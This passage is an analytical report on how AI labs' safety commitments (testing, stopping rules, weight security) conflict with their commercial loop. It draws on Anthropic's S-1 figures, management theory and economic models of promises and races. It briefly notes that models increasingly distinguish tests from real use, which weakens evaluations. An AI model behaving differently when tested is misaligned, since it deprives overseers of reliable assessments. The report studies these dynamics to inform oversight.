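# When safety commitments conflict with what makes an AI lab successful

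## How AI labs create value and what their safety commitments ask of them

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make public promises about how they will limit the risks of those models. This report calls these promises safety commitments, whether or not they are legally binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to withhold them from some uses, and to stop building them in certain circumstances. The labs also depend on a value-creation loop, in which better models bring users, revenue, data, talent and computing power, which the labs use to build better models. Many commitments have little effect on this loop, but others would slow or stop it. A lab that made such a promise when it faced little competition may have to decide whether to honour it when a rival is ahead.

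### The value-creation loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed the loop in unusual detail. US law required it to describe its business to investors before it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments contain figures for most steps of the loop.

The loop starts with computing power (compute), the specialised chips and data centres that labs use to train and run their models. During training, the chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Afterwards, they run the finished model for customers. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026), Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving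 customers, so roughly four-fifths of this spending went into future models.

A lab makes money from a trained model by selling access to it. Anthropic's revenue for the same half-year was $16.28 billion, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay according to how much they use the models. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and they move to new models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A lab in this position cannot rely on its existing models for revenue for long.

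A weak run of models seems to hurt sales quickly. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 47 percent in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), links the slowdown to a period in which users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's competing model. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip, so the link is only plausible.

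Users supply data as well as money. Labs learn where their models fail from users' questions, corrections and abandoned attempts, and they use some of this material for training. There is little public evidence on this step. Labs generally promise business customers not to train on their data by default, and business customers bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so users' data probably contributes less to the loop than their money does.

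Growth then attracts capital and staff. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors had seen its return on compute improve. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, and by the June quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, with training costs included (Lorica, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The company now takes in over $6.6 million a year per employee, up from $1.4 million twelve months earlier, which leaves it a good deal of room to outbid other employers for scarce researchers.

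The lab spends the money on more compute, which it has to order years ahead. By the time of its November amendment, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to an investor's note, AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Ordering late costs more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, largely because it had rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts at much higher prices. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", in a passage that Herrera and Kahn quote.

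Anthropic is less constrained than these figures can make it look. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, and AdValorem notes that about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions that have to be met first. The company could probably afford a delay of some months, and outside shareholders could not easily block one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and its co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The pressure on its safety commitments comes mostly from its bills and its competitors.

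### The inner loop

Within the commercial cycle, labs have a shorter one that needs no customers, in which their models write code and do research for their successors. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reports from Anthropic's S-1 that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code. According to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company's Anthropic Institute had said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of newly merged code, and had estimated that a typical engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast, because someone still has to choose the experiments, find the compute to run them and interpret the results.

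Even so, Anthropic has bet heavily on the inner loop. Mowshowitz sees "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of its business plan, and according to his reading of the filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Safety researchers worry about the same process, because a lab that hands research to its models may improve them faster than it can check them. Three days after the company confidentially submitted its first draft of the S-1, the Anthropic Institute published a recommendation that the world keep open the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models.

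### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most of the commitments that could interrupt either loop are in a lab's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The lab first names the dangers it will watch for, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. It then tests its models, and if one reaches a threshold, the lab has to protect the model's weights better against theft, restrict what users can get out of the model, or both.

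*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes two capability levels in OpenAI's policy. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plan to release the model.

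A few companies introduced such policies on their own initiative in 2023. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), risk management in the industry remained mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to make some practices legal requirements.

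One of Anthropic's thresholds applies directly to the inner loop, because it concerns what the company calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo found that Anthropic had added a warning to its amended filing of 2 November 2026 that it might meet this definition imminently. In a further amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expects from future models. Extra safety rules are therefore triggered by the same ability that Anthropic has told investors it needs to compete.

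### Five types of commitment

Safety commitments affect different steps of the loop. A lab can promise a share of its compute, staff or budget for safety work. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. A pledge like this takes compute from the first step of the loop, because chips that run safety experiments are not training the next product. For scale, a fifth of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $1.9 billion, twice its operating profit for the second quarter. A lab may recover part of this cost, since customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably.

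Many safety frameworks require tests at intervals during training, before release and again afterwards. The main drawback for a lab is the time they take. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a month of testing uses up a noticeable part of a model's best earning period, although customers keep paying for the older model in the meantime. Tests can also help a lab commercially by catching faults that would have embarrassed the product team. But they are getting harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a quick test gives less assurance than it did, and a lab that wants the same assurance has to spend longer on testing.

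A stopping commitment is a promise to delay or halt training or release unless a stated safety condition is met. Under Meta's framework, for example, Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. No other type of commitment can halt the loop outright. A lab that stopped would still be paying for compute it had ordered years before, while its customers compared its ageing model with a rival's new one. Labs therefore face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all showed restraint but each loses by showing it alone. Some have responded with an escape clause, which lets a lab relax a commitment if competitors do not keep a similar one. Anthropic took a related position in its S-1. According to Mowshowitz, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would accept slower development only if the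 whole industry did.

Limits on products or customers take effect when a lab sells its models. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Such safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate biologists, but the company still earns revenue from the product. Refusing to sell to a particular customer costs the lab whatever that customer would have paid, which may be very little or a large government contract.

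Disclosure is usually the easiest safety promise to keep. Publishing its framework and test results gives buyers, recruits and investors a reason to trust a lab, which helps its business. Disclosure is harder when the facts are unwelcome, as with a warning in a share prospectus that the company is close to its own safety threshold. Lawmakers have also taken up this type of promise first. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Publishing is therefore now a legal duty for these developers, and the duty to comply gives their other promises some legal force, although each lab still writes its own framework.

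### What can happen to a promise

Suppose a lab has promised to test every new model for weapons knowledge and to publish the results on the day of release. The lab keeps the commitment if it does both, and keeps it late if it runs the tests but publishes the results six weeks after customers have started using the model. It reinterprets the commitment if it leaves the text in place but reads it as not applying to the new model, for example by calling the model an update of the old one and skipping the tests. It rewrites the commitment if it changes the text so that it requires less, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. It breaks the commitment if it releases the model untested while the original words still plainly cover it.

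Telling these outcomes apart takes some judgement. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included provisions for updates, and a lab that learns that a test is useless ought to drop it. The timing and direction of a change help to distinguish honest revision from retreat. A lab that loosens a rule years before any model comes near it has a better claim to honest revision than one that does so in the month when the rule would have delayed a launch. Escape clauses are also hard to classify, because a lab that invokes a clause it published in advance has kept its word, but the public may get none of the protection it expected.

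Outsiders learn more about a lab's reliability when it keeps a promise that requires a sacrifice. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be steadfast, meaning it always keeps its promises, or loose, meaning it keeps a promise that requires a real sacrifice only one time in five. If the lab keeps a promise that requires no sacrifice, the outsider's estimate that it is steadfast stays at 50 percent, because both kinds of lab would have kept it. If the lab keeps a promise that requires a real sacrifice, the estimate rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any pair of labs that differ only in how they behave under pressure.

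A lab that has never broken a commitment to stop may therefore have given very little evidence that it would stop when required. Its models may never have come near the threshold, or it may have set the threshold so high that no model was likely to reach it. A lab that publicly gives up a sale may also lose less than it appears to, because the decision may win it other customers. The most informative cases are those in which a lab had a finished model and waiting customers, but its own rules did not yet allow a release.

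## What theories of business strengths predict

A lab can break a promise without anyone deciding to, because its staff are busy with other work or have never practised what the promise requires. Since the 1980s, scholars of strategic management, the field that studies why some firms outperform others, have examined how firms build strengths and why those strengths make some later changes difficult. Their theories give reasons to expect some safety commitments to outlast others.

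### Strengths that money cannot buy quickly

The resource-based view is the theory that lasting advantage comes from resources that are valuable, rare and hard to copy or replace. Wernerfelt (1984), in *A Resource-Based View of the Firm*, started from the firm's own assets, whereas most of the formal tools that economists offered strategists in the early 1980s dealt with products and markets. He defined a resource as anything that could be a strength or weakness of a firm, such as a brand name, skilled staff, machinery, trade contacts or an efficient procedure. An AI lab's resources would include its data centres, its researchers, their knowledge of how to train large models, and its reputation.

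Some resources make it harder for others to catch up. A firm with a technological lead earns more, so it can hire better people, who extend the lead. Wernerfelt compared such a firm to a tall tree in a low forest, which gets more sun and so grows faster. The value-creation loop works the same way. But Wernerfelt also noted that followers often find it easier to reinvent an idea than the leader did to invent it, so the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead.

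In 1991 Jay Barney turned the idea into four tests, which are restated in *Development of the resource based view of the firm* (Lockett et al., 2009). A resource supports a lasting advantage if it is valuable (it helps the firm exploit an opportunity or neutralise a threat), rare, impossible for rivals to imitate, and impossible to substitute. Advanced chips are valuable and sometimes scarce, but any lab with enough money can order them. Practical knowledge of how to carry out a very large training run passes more of the tests. A reputation for keeping safety promises is rare and slow to copy, but it is valuable only if customers, recruits or governments treat a lab better because of it.

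Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, give the fullest account of why some assets are hard to copy. They argued that many important assets are not for sale, in reply to Barney's 1986 argument that firms buy the resources they need in markets, where the price should roughly match what the resource will earn. A firm has to earn its customers' trust, for instance, through a history of honest dealing. They compared such an asset to the water in a bathtub. A firm can turn the tap at once by changing what it spends this year, but the water level changes only gradually, and some water is always leaking out.

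Firms that try to build up a resource quickly waste money. Dierickx and Cool called this effect time compression diseconomies, and gave the example of business students, who learn less in one year than in two even if every input except time is doubled. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* contains a formal model in which the effect follows from diminishing returns to effort. In a simple version, suppose that a year of safety research adds knowledge in proportion to the square root of what a lab spends. A lab that spends $100 million a year for four years gains 4 × √100 = 40 units. A lab that spends the whole $400 million in one year gains √400 = 20 units, half as much for the same money. The square root is an assumption made for illustration, but with any curve that flattens, a lab would still learn more by spreading out its spending.

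Dierickx and Cool described several other properties of the process. A firm that already has much of an asset often finds it easier to add more. Growth in one asset can also depend on the level of another. For example, a company with a service network can learn from the customers it visits how to improve its products. Assets decay without maintenance. Sometimes even the owner doesn't know exactly how it acquired an asset, which makes imitation very hard.

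Safety knowledge at a lab seems to have most of these properties. It depends on another asset, because researchers need access to the most capable models to study them. It also decays fast, since the lab may learn little about this year's model from a test that worked on last year's. A lab that neglects safety research for two years therefore cannot expect to make up the loss with one large budget.

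### Renewing a firm's strengths

By the 1990s some scholars thought the resource-based view was too static. Teece (2025) writes in *Dynamic Capabilities and Related Paradigms* that it left the impression that a firm with the right assets could run on autopilot, when firms had to keep moving faster just to stay competitive. In 1997 Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen published an alternative based on dynamic capabilities, which they defined as a firm's ability to "integrate, build, and reconfigure internal and external competences" as its surroundings change. Teece later grouped these capabilities into sensing (noticing a change), seizing (committing resources to it) and transforming (rearranging the firm to suit it).

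He contrasts these with ordinary capabilities, the operations and administration that let a firm make and sell its current products. A firm can become so good at the ordinary kind that it loses the will to change. Teece's *Dynamic Capabilities*, a companion volume, gives the example of Ford, which organised its whole production process around the Model T. When the market shifted, Ford took so long to bring out the Model A that General Motors overtook it and kept the lead for decades.

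*The historical evolution of dynamic capabilities* (Cristofaro, Giardino and Teece, 2026) reviewed 140 articles published between 1997 and 2026 and divided them into five phases. The early articles dealt mostly with how firms rearrange their resources. Later ones also covered managers' thinking, networks of partner firms, and firms' attempts to shape their surroundings as well as adapt to them. The review also identified five tensions that scholars have repeatedly reframed but not resolved, including those between stability and flexibility and between organisational routines and managers' own judgement.

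For a stopping commitment, the most important tension is between stability and flexibility, because such a commitment is a decision made in advance not to adapt in a certain way. A lab that is good at sensing will see early that its models are approaching a capability threshold. It can use the warning to build the required safeguards in time, or to change the threshold. Both count as skilful adaptation in Teece's framework, which measures success by long-run profit. Changing the threshold is usually quicker, because a lab can revise a policy document in a few weeks, while new organisational capabilities take time to build, as Teece stresses. A more adaptable lab is therefore not necessarily more likely to keep its commitment.

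### How strengths become obstacles

A core rigidity is a strength that becomes an obstacle when a firm needs to do something its established skills and values do not support. Dorothy Leonard-Barton introduced the term in a 1992 article, reprinted as Leonard (2011), *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*. She examined twenty projects to develop new products or processes in five firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, three of the firms were Ford, Chaparral Steel and Hewlett-Packard, and the other two were anonymous. She divided a core capability into technical systems, skills, managerial systems and values, which were her main addition, and looked at how each helped or hindered the projects. A firm that admires one kind of work gives it status, which draws the best people to it and leaves other kinds of work short of talent.

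Her cases illustrate the idea well, but they cannot show how common it is, since five firms are not a representative sample. According to AcaWiki, many later authors cite the article, but most use it as a disclaimer, and few have studied the harm that strengths can do. There is stronger evidence that success makes firms slow to change. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, followed the airline and trucking industries over ten years and ran a laboratory experiment. In both studies, greater past success led to greater persistence with the old strategy after a radical change in the environment, and that persistence worsened performance.

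Part of the explanation lies in how organisations learn. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe firms as collections of routines, which people repeat when they seem to work. Practice makes a routine cheaper. Studies of aircraft factories found that the labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, an illustrative value, the labour cost of the hundredth airframe is about 23 percent of that of the first.

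Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which a firm gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and improves at it. The firm never gains enough experience with a better procedure to make that one rewarding. At a lab, the inferior procedure might be a set of quick automated tests, and the better one a slow investigation of why a model behaves as it does. After a hundred releases, the quick tests run smoothly and everyone knows how to read the results. The slow investigation still takes as much effort as a first attempt, so it looks like a poor use of time.

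Levitt and March also describe superstitious learning, in which people draw confident lessons from results that their actions did not cause. In very good times, almost any routine appears to succeed. A lab that has had no disaster may conclude that its safety tests are good enough, although its models may not have been capable of causing one.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, studied how firms divide their effort between exploration (trying new things) and exploitation (refining what they already do). The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and often benefit a distant part of the organisation. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, so firms that learn from feedback drift towards it. Most research on severe AI risks has the features of exploration. A product team knows within days whether users like a change, whereas a team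 working on a danger that may never arrive might wait years to learn whether its work was useful.

March also built a simulation in which 50 people started with random beliefs about 30 facts and their organisation had an official set of beliefs, which he called its code. In each period, people adopted the code's beliefs with a certain probability, and the code was updated from the beliefs of those people whose views were more accurate than the code. If *k* more of these better-informed people disagree with one of the code's beliefs than agree with it, the chance that the belief stays the same is (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ measures how readily the code is updated. With p₂ at 0.5 and *k* at 3, the belief changes seven times in eight.

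Organisations learned the most when the code learned quickly and members conformed slowly, because the code could learn only from people who still disagreed with it. Slow conformers contributed more than their share of the new knowledge, but fast conformers got most of the benefit. March pointed out that individuals had no obvious reason to be slow. For a lab, this suggests that employees who keep worrying about a risk after most colleagues have stopped are useful to the organisation, though they may not do well there themselves.

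Customers pull resources in the same direction as quick feedback does. Christensen and Bower's 1996 study of the disk drive industry examined why leading firms lost their position when technology changed. The firms did well at innovations their main customers wanted but failed at simpler technologies that were at first useful only in new markets, because managers gave money and staff to projects aimed at powerful customers. Projects without customers languished even if nobody opposed them, because each quarter they had to compete for engineers with something a large buyer had asked for.

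### Four predictions for AI labs

None of this research covers safety commitments. Cristofaro and colleagues list AI-enabled strategic renewal among the newest topics in their field, but that topic concerns how firms use AI to change, and none of the five tensions they describe involves promises to the public. The four predictions below are inferences from theories built for other purposes.

Safety practices that use the same skills as the value-creation loop should grow. If the same engineers, data and tools improve both the product and its safety, each advance in one makes the other easier to improve, as with the connected assets that Dierickx and Cool describe. The lab also repeats these practices with every model, so it learns to do them more efficiently. The prediction would be wrong if labs let such practices decline while business was good, or if practices with no commercial use grew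 just as fast.

These theories predict that labs will reinterpret or rewrite stopping commitments before those commitments bind. Levitt and March observe that organisations often change the indicators by which they measure success, and sometimes make an exception to a rule while declaring that it sets no precedent. A lab under pressure can likewise redefine what counts as reaching a threshold, or treat one model as a special case. Dierickx and Cool argue that a firm's threat to rivals is credible when it rests on something the firm cannot quickly change, such as factory capacity, and weak when it rests on something the firm can adjust at will, such as advertising. By the same reasoning, a stopping commitment that exists only as text on a lab's website is weak, because the lab can easily change it.

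The theories explain the pressure on a commitment better than they explain the timing, so predicting that a lab will revise it before a threshold applies requires an extra assumption. A lab can usually see a threshold coming in its test results, and it probably loses less trust by changing a rule early than by breaking it in public. If so, outright violations will be rare and revisions will cluster in the months before a threshold would apply. If a lab held back a finished model under the original wording, that would be evidence against the prediction.

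Theories of business strengths predict that a separate safety unit will lose out when resources are scarce, because few paying customers push for its work and its results come late. This may not matter much in a good year, but in a shortage managers have to rank requests, and product teams can point to revenue. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals of compute in 2026 show that such shortages occur.

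There are still arguments for a separate unit. Levitt and March note that departments become advocates for the rules they look after, and March's simulation suggests that people outside the mainstream preserve knowledge the organisation would otherwise lose. Separation may protect a safety team's judgement while making it harder for the team to get chips and staff. The useful evidence is whether the unit's share of compute falls during a shortage, since a budget that rises along with everyone else's shows little.

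Finally, a promise with no working routine behind it can be expected to fail when the lab first needs it. According to Levitt and March, organisations struggle to retrieve skills they seldom use. A promise to halt training requires someone with authority to order it, engineers who know how to save the work safely, and an agreed test for starting again. A lab without these would have to arrange them in a few days and under commercial pressure, when time compression does the most harm.

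Teece would probably disagree with this last prediction. He argues that many strategic decisions are too rare to become routines, and that good managers improvise them from first principles. That may well be true of the decision to stop, but carrying it out involves many people who need to know what to do. Levitt and March mention that organizations can partly make up for the rarity of an event by constructing histories of things that might have happened and learning from them. For a lab, this would mean rehearsing a halt. The prediction would be wrong if a lab that had never rehearsed a halt stopped promptly and completely when its rules required it.

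### When a constraint becomes a strength

Stuart Hart was more hopeful about a similar problem. In *A Natural-Resource-Based View of the Firm* (1995), he argued that environmental limits would force companies to develop new capabilities, some of which would give them a competitive advantage. He described three strategies. Companies that prevent pollution, instead of cleaning it up afterwards, waste less material, which lowers their costs. Companies that take responsibility for a product over its whole life involve outside groups in its design and may get ahead of rivals, for instance by shaping the standards that others must later meet. Companies that pursue sustainable development accept costs now in the hope of a strong position in future markets.

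On this view, a lab that accepts a demanding safety rule early has to learn how to satisfy it, and that knowledge becomes an asset. When governments or large customers later require the same thing, the lab is ready before its rivals. Time compression protects its lead, because rivals cannot gain several years of experience in a few months. Dierickx and Cool's account of trust also supports Hart. If firms earn trust through a history of honest dealing, then a lab that visibly keeps a costly promise adds to an asset that money cannot buy.

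Whether Hart or the four predictions fit labs better depends largely on who pays for safety and when. Preventing pollution often saves a factory money within a few years. A lab that pauses training gets no comparable saving, and most of the people it protects are not its customers. Hart's argument therefore works best for safety measures that buyers can see or that regulators are likely to demand. It works less well for a pause, because nobody can observe the accident it prevents. Hart argues that such gains are possible but gives little evidence of how often they occur, because he left his propositions for others to test.

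Rigidity could also protect a promise. If a lab's release software will not publish a model until the safety team has entered its results, and staff have worked this way for years, skipping the step takes effort and someone will object. Leonard-Barton's point about values also applies. In a company that admires caution and recruits people who share that value, a manager who wants to drop a safeguard may meet the resistance that innovators usually face. Because the same inertia makes new promises hard to carry out, commitments should be most fragile when they are new and safer once they are part of daily work.

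### Four safety measures compared

Suppose a lab promises to train its models to follow instructions, to filter out requests for dangerous help, to protect its model weights from theft, and to pause training if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

Theories of business strengths predict that instruction-following training will flourish. Customers pay for models that do what they ask, feedback is quick, and the work uses the same skills as product development. It needs no separate unit, and the lab uses the same routine for every model. The risk is a competency trap, in which a lab becomes extremely good at making models that please users and score well on tests, and takes this as proof of safety in general. A model that reliably follows instructions will also follow harmful ones unless the lab has trained it to refuse.

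Building misuse filters takes some of the same skills as the loop, since engineers use familiar methods for training models. Business customers may also welcome filters as protection against scandal. But honest users complain when a filter blocks them, while people it protects from an attack never learn that it did. The theories therefore suggest that labs will keep their filters but adjust them to reduce complaints. In a compute shortage, a lab might switch to a smaller filter that needs less compute, without announcing a policy change. It would still have filters, as promised, but they would offer less protection.

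A lab has a commercial reason to keep its promise to protect model weights, up to a point. The weights are among its most valuable assets, and a thief could give a rival the result of a very expensive training run, so ordinary security should improve as the company grows. Protection against the best-equipped attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, is harder to sustain. It may require the lab to limit which employees can access the weights and to separate computers that researchers would like to connect, which slows research on the next model. A promise to provide this stronger protection is a likely candidate for rewriting, for example to cover fewer kinds of attackers.

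The training pause does worst on almost every count. It uses few of the skills that make the lab successful, no ordinary customer asks for it, and the lab may never have practised it. The lab could lose less revenue at first than it seems, because if demand exceeds what it can serve, it could use the idle training chips to run existing models for customers. It loses more later, when its next model falls behind a rival's. The theories predict that a lab will revise the promise as the threshold approaches, and that if it does not, it will halt training slowly and incompletely. Hart's argument supports the pause only if governments or customers reward the lab for it, or if it gives the lab time to develop a safeguard that others will soon need.

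| Measure | Shares skills with the loop | Has paying customers behind it | Gets regular practice | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grows |
| Misuse filters | Partly | Some | Yes | Stay, but may weaken under cost pressure |
| Protection of model weights | Partly | Indirectly | Yes, for ordinary security | Basic protection grows; stricter limits come under pressure |
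| Training pause | Barely | Rarely | Usually not | The lab revises it early or carries it out badly |

### Objections to the theories

Richard Priem and John Butler argued in 2001 that the resource-based view is circular. Barney had said that valuable and rare resources can be sources of competitive advantage. But he defined a valuable resource as one that makes a firm more efficient or effective, and an advantage as a strategy that creates value and that rivals are not also pursuing. Under these definitions the claim is true by definition, so no observation could refute it. Priem and Butler also objected that different combinations of resources might produce the same value, and that the theory paid too little attention to product markets, where customers decide what a resource is worth.

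Barney replied that one can restate most theories of strategy as tautologies by making their terms general enough. He thought the important question was whether researchers can measure the main terms separately and so make claims that might turn out false. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves whoever applies the theory to do that measuring. Someone studying labs could easily see that a safety practice had survived and decide from that alone that it must have shared skills with the loop.

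A fair test would classify each practice before looking at what happened to it. A researcher could record which staff and tools the practice uses, whether customers pay for it and how often the lab performs it. The table above is a rough classification of this kind, but it is based on general knowledge of how labs work rather than measurements inside one.

Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin raised a different objection in *Dynamic Capabilities: What Are They?* (2000). They argued that dynamic capabilities are mostly identifiable processes, such as developing products or forming alliances, and that effective versions are similar across firms. Rivals can develop them in different ways, so the processes alone cannot give a firm a lasting advantage. They added that in very fast-moving markets these capabilities consist of a few simple rules and much improvisation, and are hard to sustain.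 Teece's distinction between ordinary and dynamic capabilities offers an answer. Practices that a firm can measure and compare with those of others are ordinary capabilities, which rivals can copy or learn from consultants. The judgement needed to choose and combine these practices is much harder to copy.

If Eisenhardt and Martin are right, a lab that works out how to test a model thoroughly or halt a training run cleanly will not keep the method to itself for long. That lab would gain less from going first than Hart hoped, but other labs could adopt the method cheaply, and the routines needed to keep a safety promise would be easier to acquire than the learning curve suggests. If Teece is right, the written procedures will spread but the judgement to use them well will stay with a few managers, so a lab could copy another's safety framework almost word for word and still be unable to carry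 it out.

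## Models of promises under competition and efforts to change the incentives

A lab may be able to keep a promise and still find that doing so is against its interests. Economists have modelled such situations since the 1970s. Their work explains how an organisation can break a promise it made in good faith, and which changes to its incentives would lead it to keep its promises. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers, employees and lab leaders tried to make some of those changes.

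### Promises that are best made today and broken later

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), an article on economic policy. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but some other action will be better when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody has learned anything new. In one of their examples, a government promises inventors a temporary monopoly through patents to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could make it, so the government is tempted to withdraw the protection.

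In a simplified version of their model, a policymaker wants to make some outcome S as good as possible. S depends on a policy π, which will apply later, and on x, which is what other people do beforehand. These people look ahead, so x depends on the π they expect. On the day of the promise, a slightly stricter π is worth

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x) × (dx/dπ)

to the policymaker. The second term is the value of influencing people in advance. By the time the policy is due, x can no longer change, so only ∂S/∂π counts. The best policy is then different from the promised one, unless the promise never affected anyone's behaviour or that behaviour did not matter.

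For a stopping commitment, π is how strictly the lab will stop, and x includes whether recruits join, customers sign up and lawmakers leave the lab alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict promise brings a lab $1 billion in such benefits. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that a model will reach the threshold, and that stopping would then cost $2 billion. When it makes the promise, the lab expects to gain $1 billion − 0.25 × $2 billion = $0.5 billion. If a model later reaches the threshold, the lab has already received the $1 billion, so stopping would cost it $2 billion and bring no further benefit.

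In this account, a lab can break a promise that its founders made sincerely, so their sincerity is weak evidence about what the lab will do later. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow and difficult to change, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. A lab could apply the idea by promising that no change to its safety framework will apply to a model already in training.

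The usual reply is that concern for its reputation can lead a lab to keep its promises. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a policymaker who faces the same temptation repeatedly may resist it in order to be believed next time. If trust is worth *b* a year to a lab, and the lab values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, it will give up a one-off gain of up to bδ/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9 and trust worth $100 million a year, the limit is $900 million. Reputation therefore works better for small, frequently tested promises than for a commitment to stop, where one temptation may be enormous. It helps very little if a lab believes that the next model will decide the race, because the lab then cares little about its reputation afterwards.

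### Work that managers cannot measure

Even a lab that wants to keep its promises has to get its employees to do the work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered an employee who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a bonus at rate α on the measured task. If the employer cannot measure the other task at all, the best rate is

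α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring for the employee, and C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes the other harder. The denominator reflects a drawback of bonuses: they expose the employee to luck, which matters more if the employee is more averse to risk (*r*) or the measure is noisier (σ²).

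The new idea is in the numerator, where the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the employee takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. Suppose measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and that B₁ is 10 and the ratio is one half. If B₂ is 8, the best bonus rate is 10 − 4 = 6. If B₂ is 20, the best rate is zero, and the employer should pay a flat salary even though it can measure the first task perfectly.

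Managers at a lab can measure benchmark scores, launch dates and revenue more easily than whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. If they strongly reward work that improves what they can easily measure, staff will do less of the other work, even if nobody tells them to. The same thing can happen within safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by November 2026. A total like this is easy to reward but hard to interpret, because it counts a trivial fix the same as one that would have stopped someone from stealing the model weights.

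Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving the easily measured tasks to some employees and the rest to others, who would work without strong bonuses. This is another argument for a separate safety unit, although such a unit could be denied resources when they are scarce.

### A race between teams

Competition gives labs a further reason to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

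A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. It ranges from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

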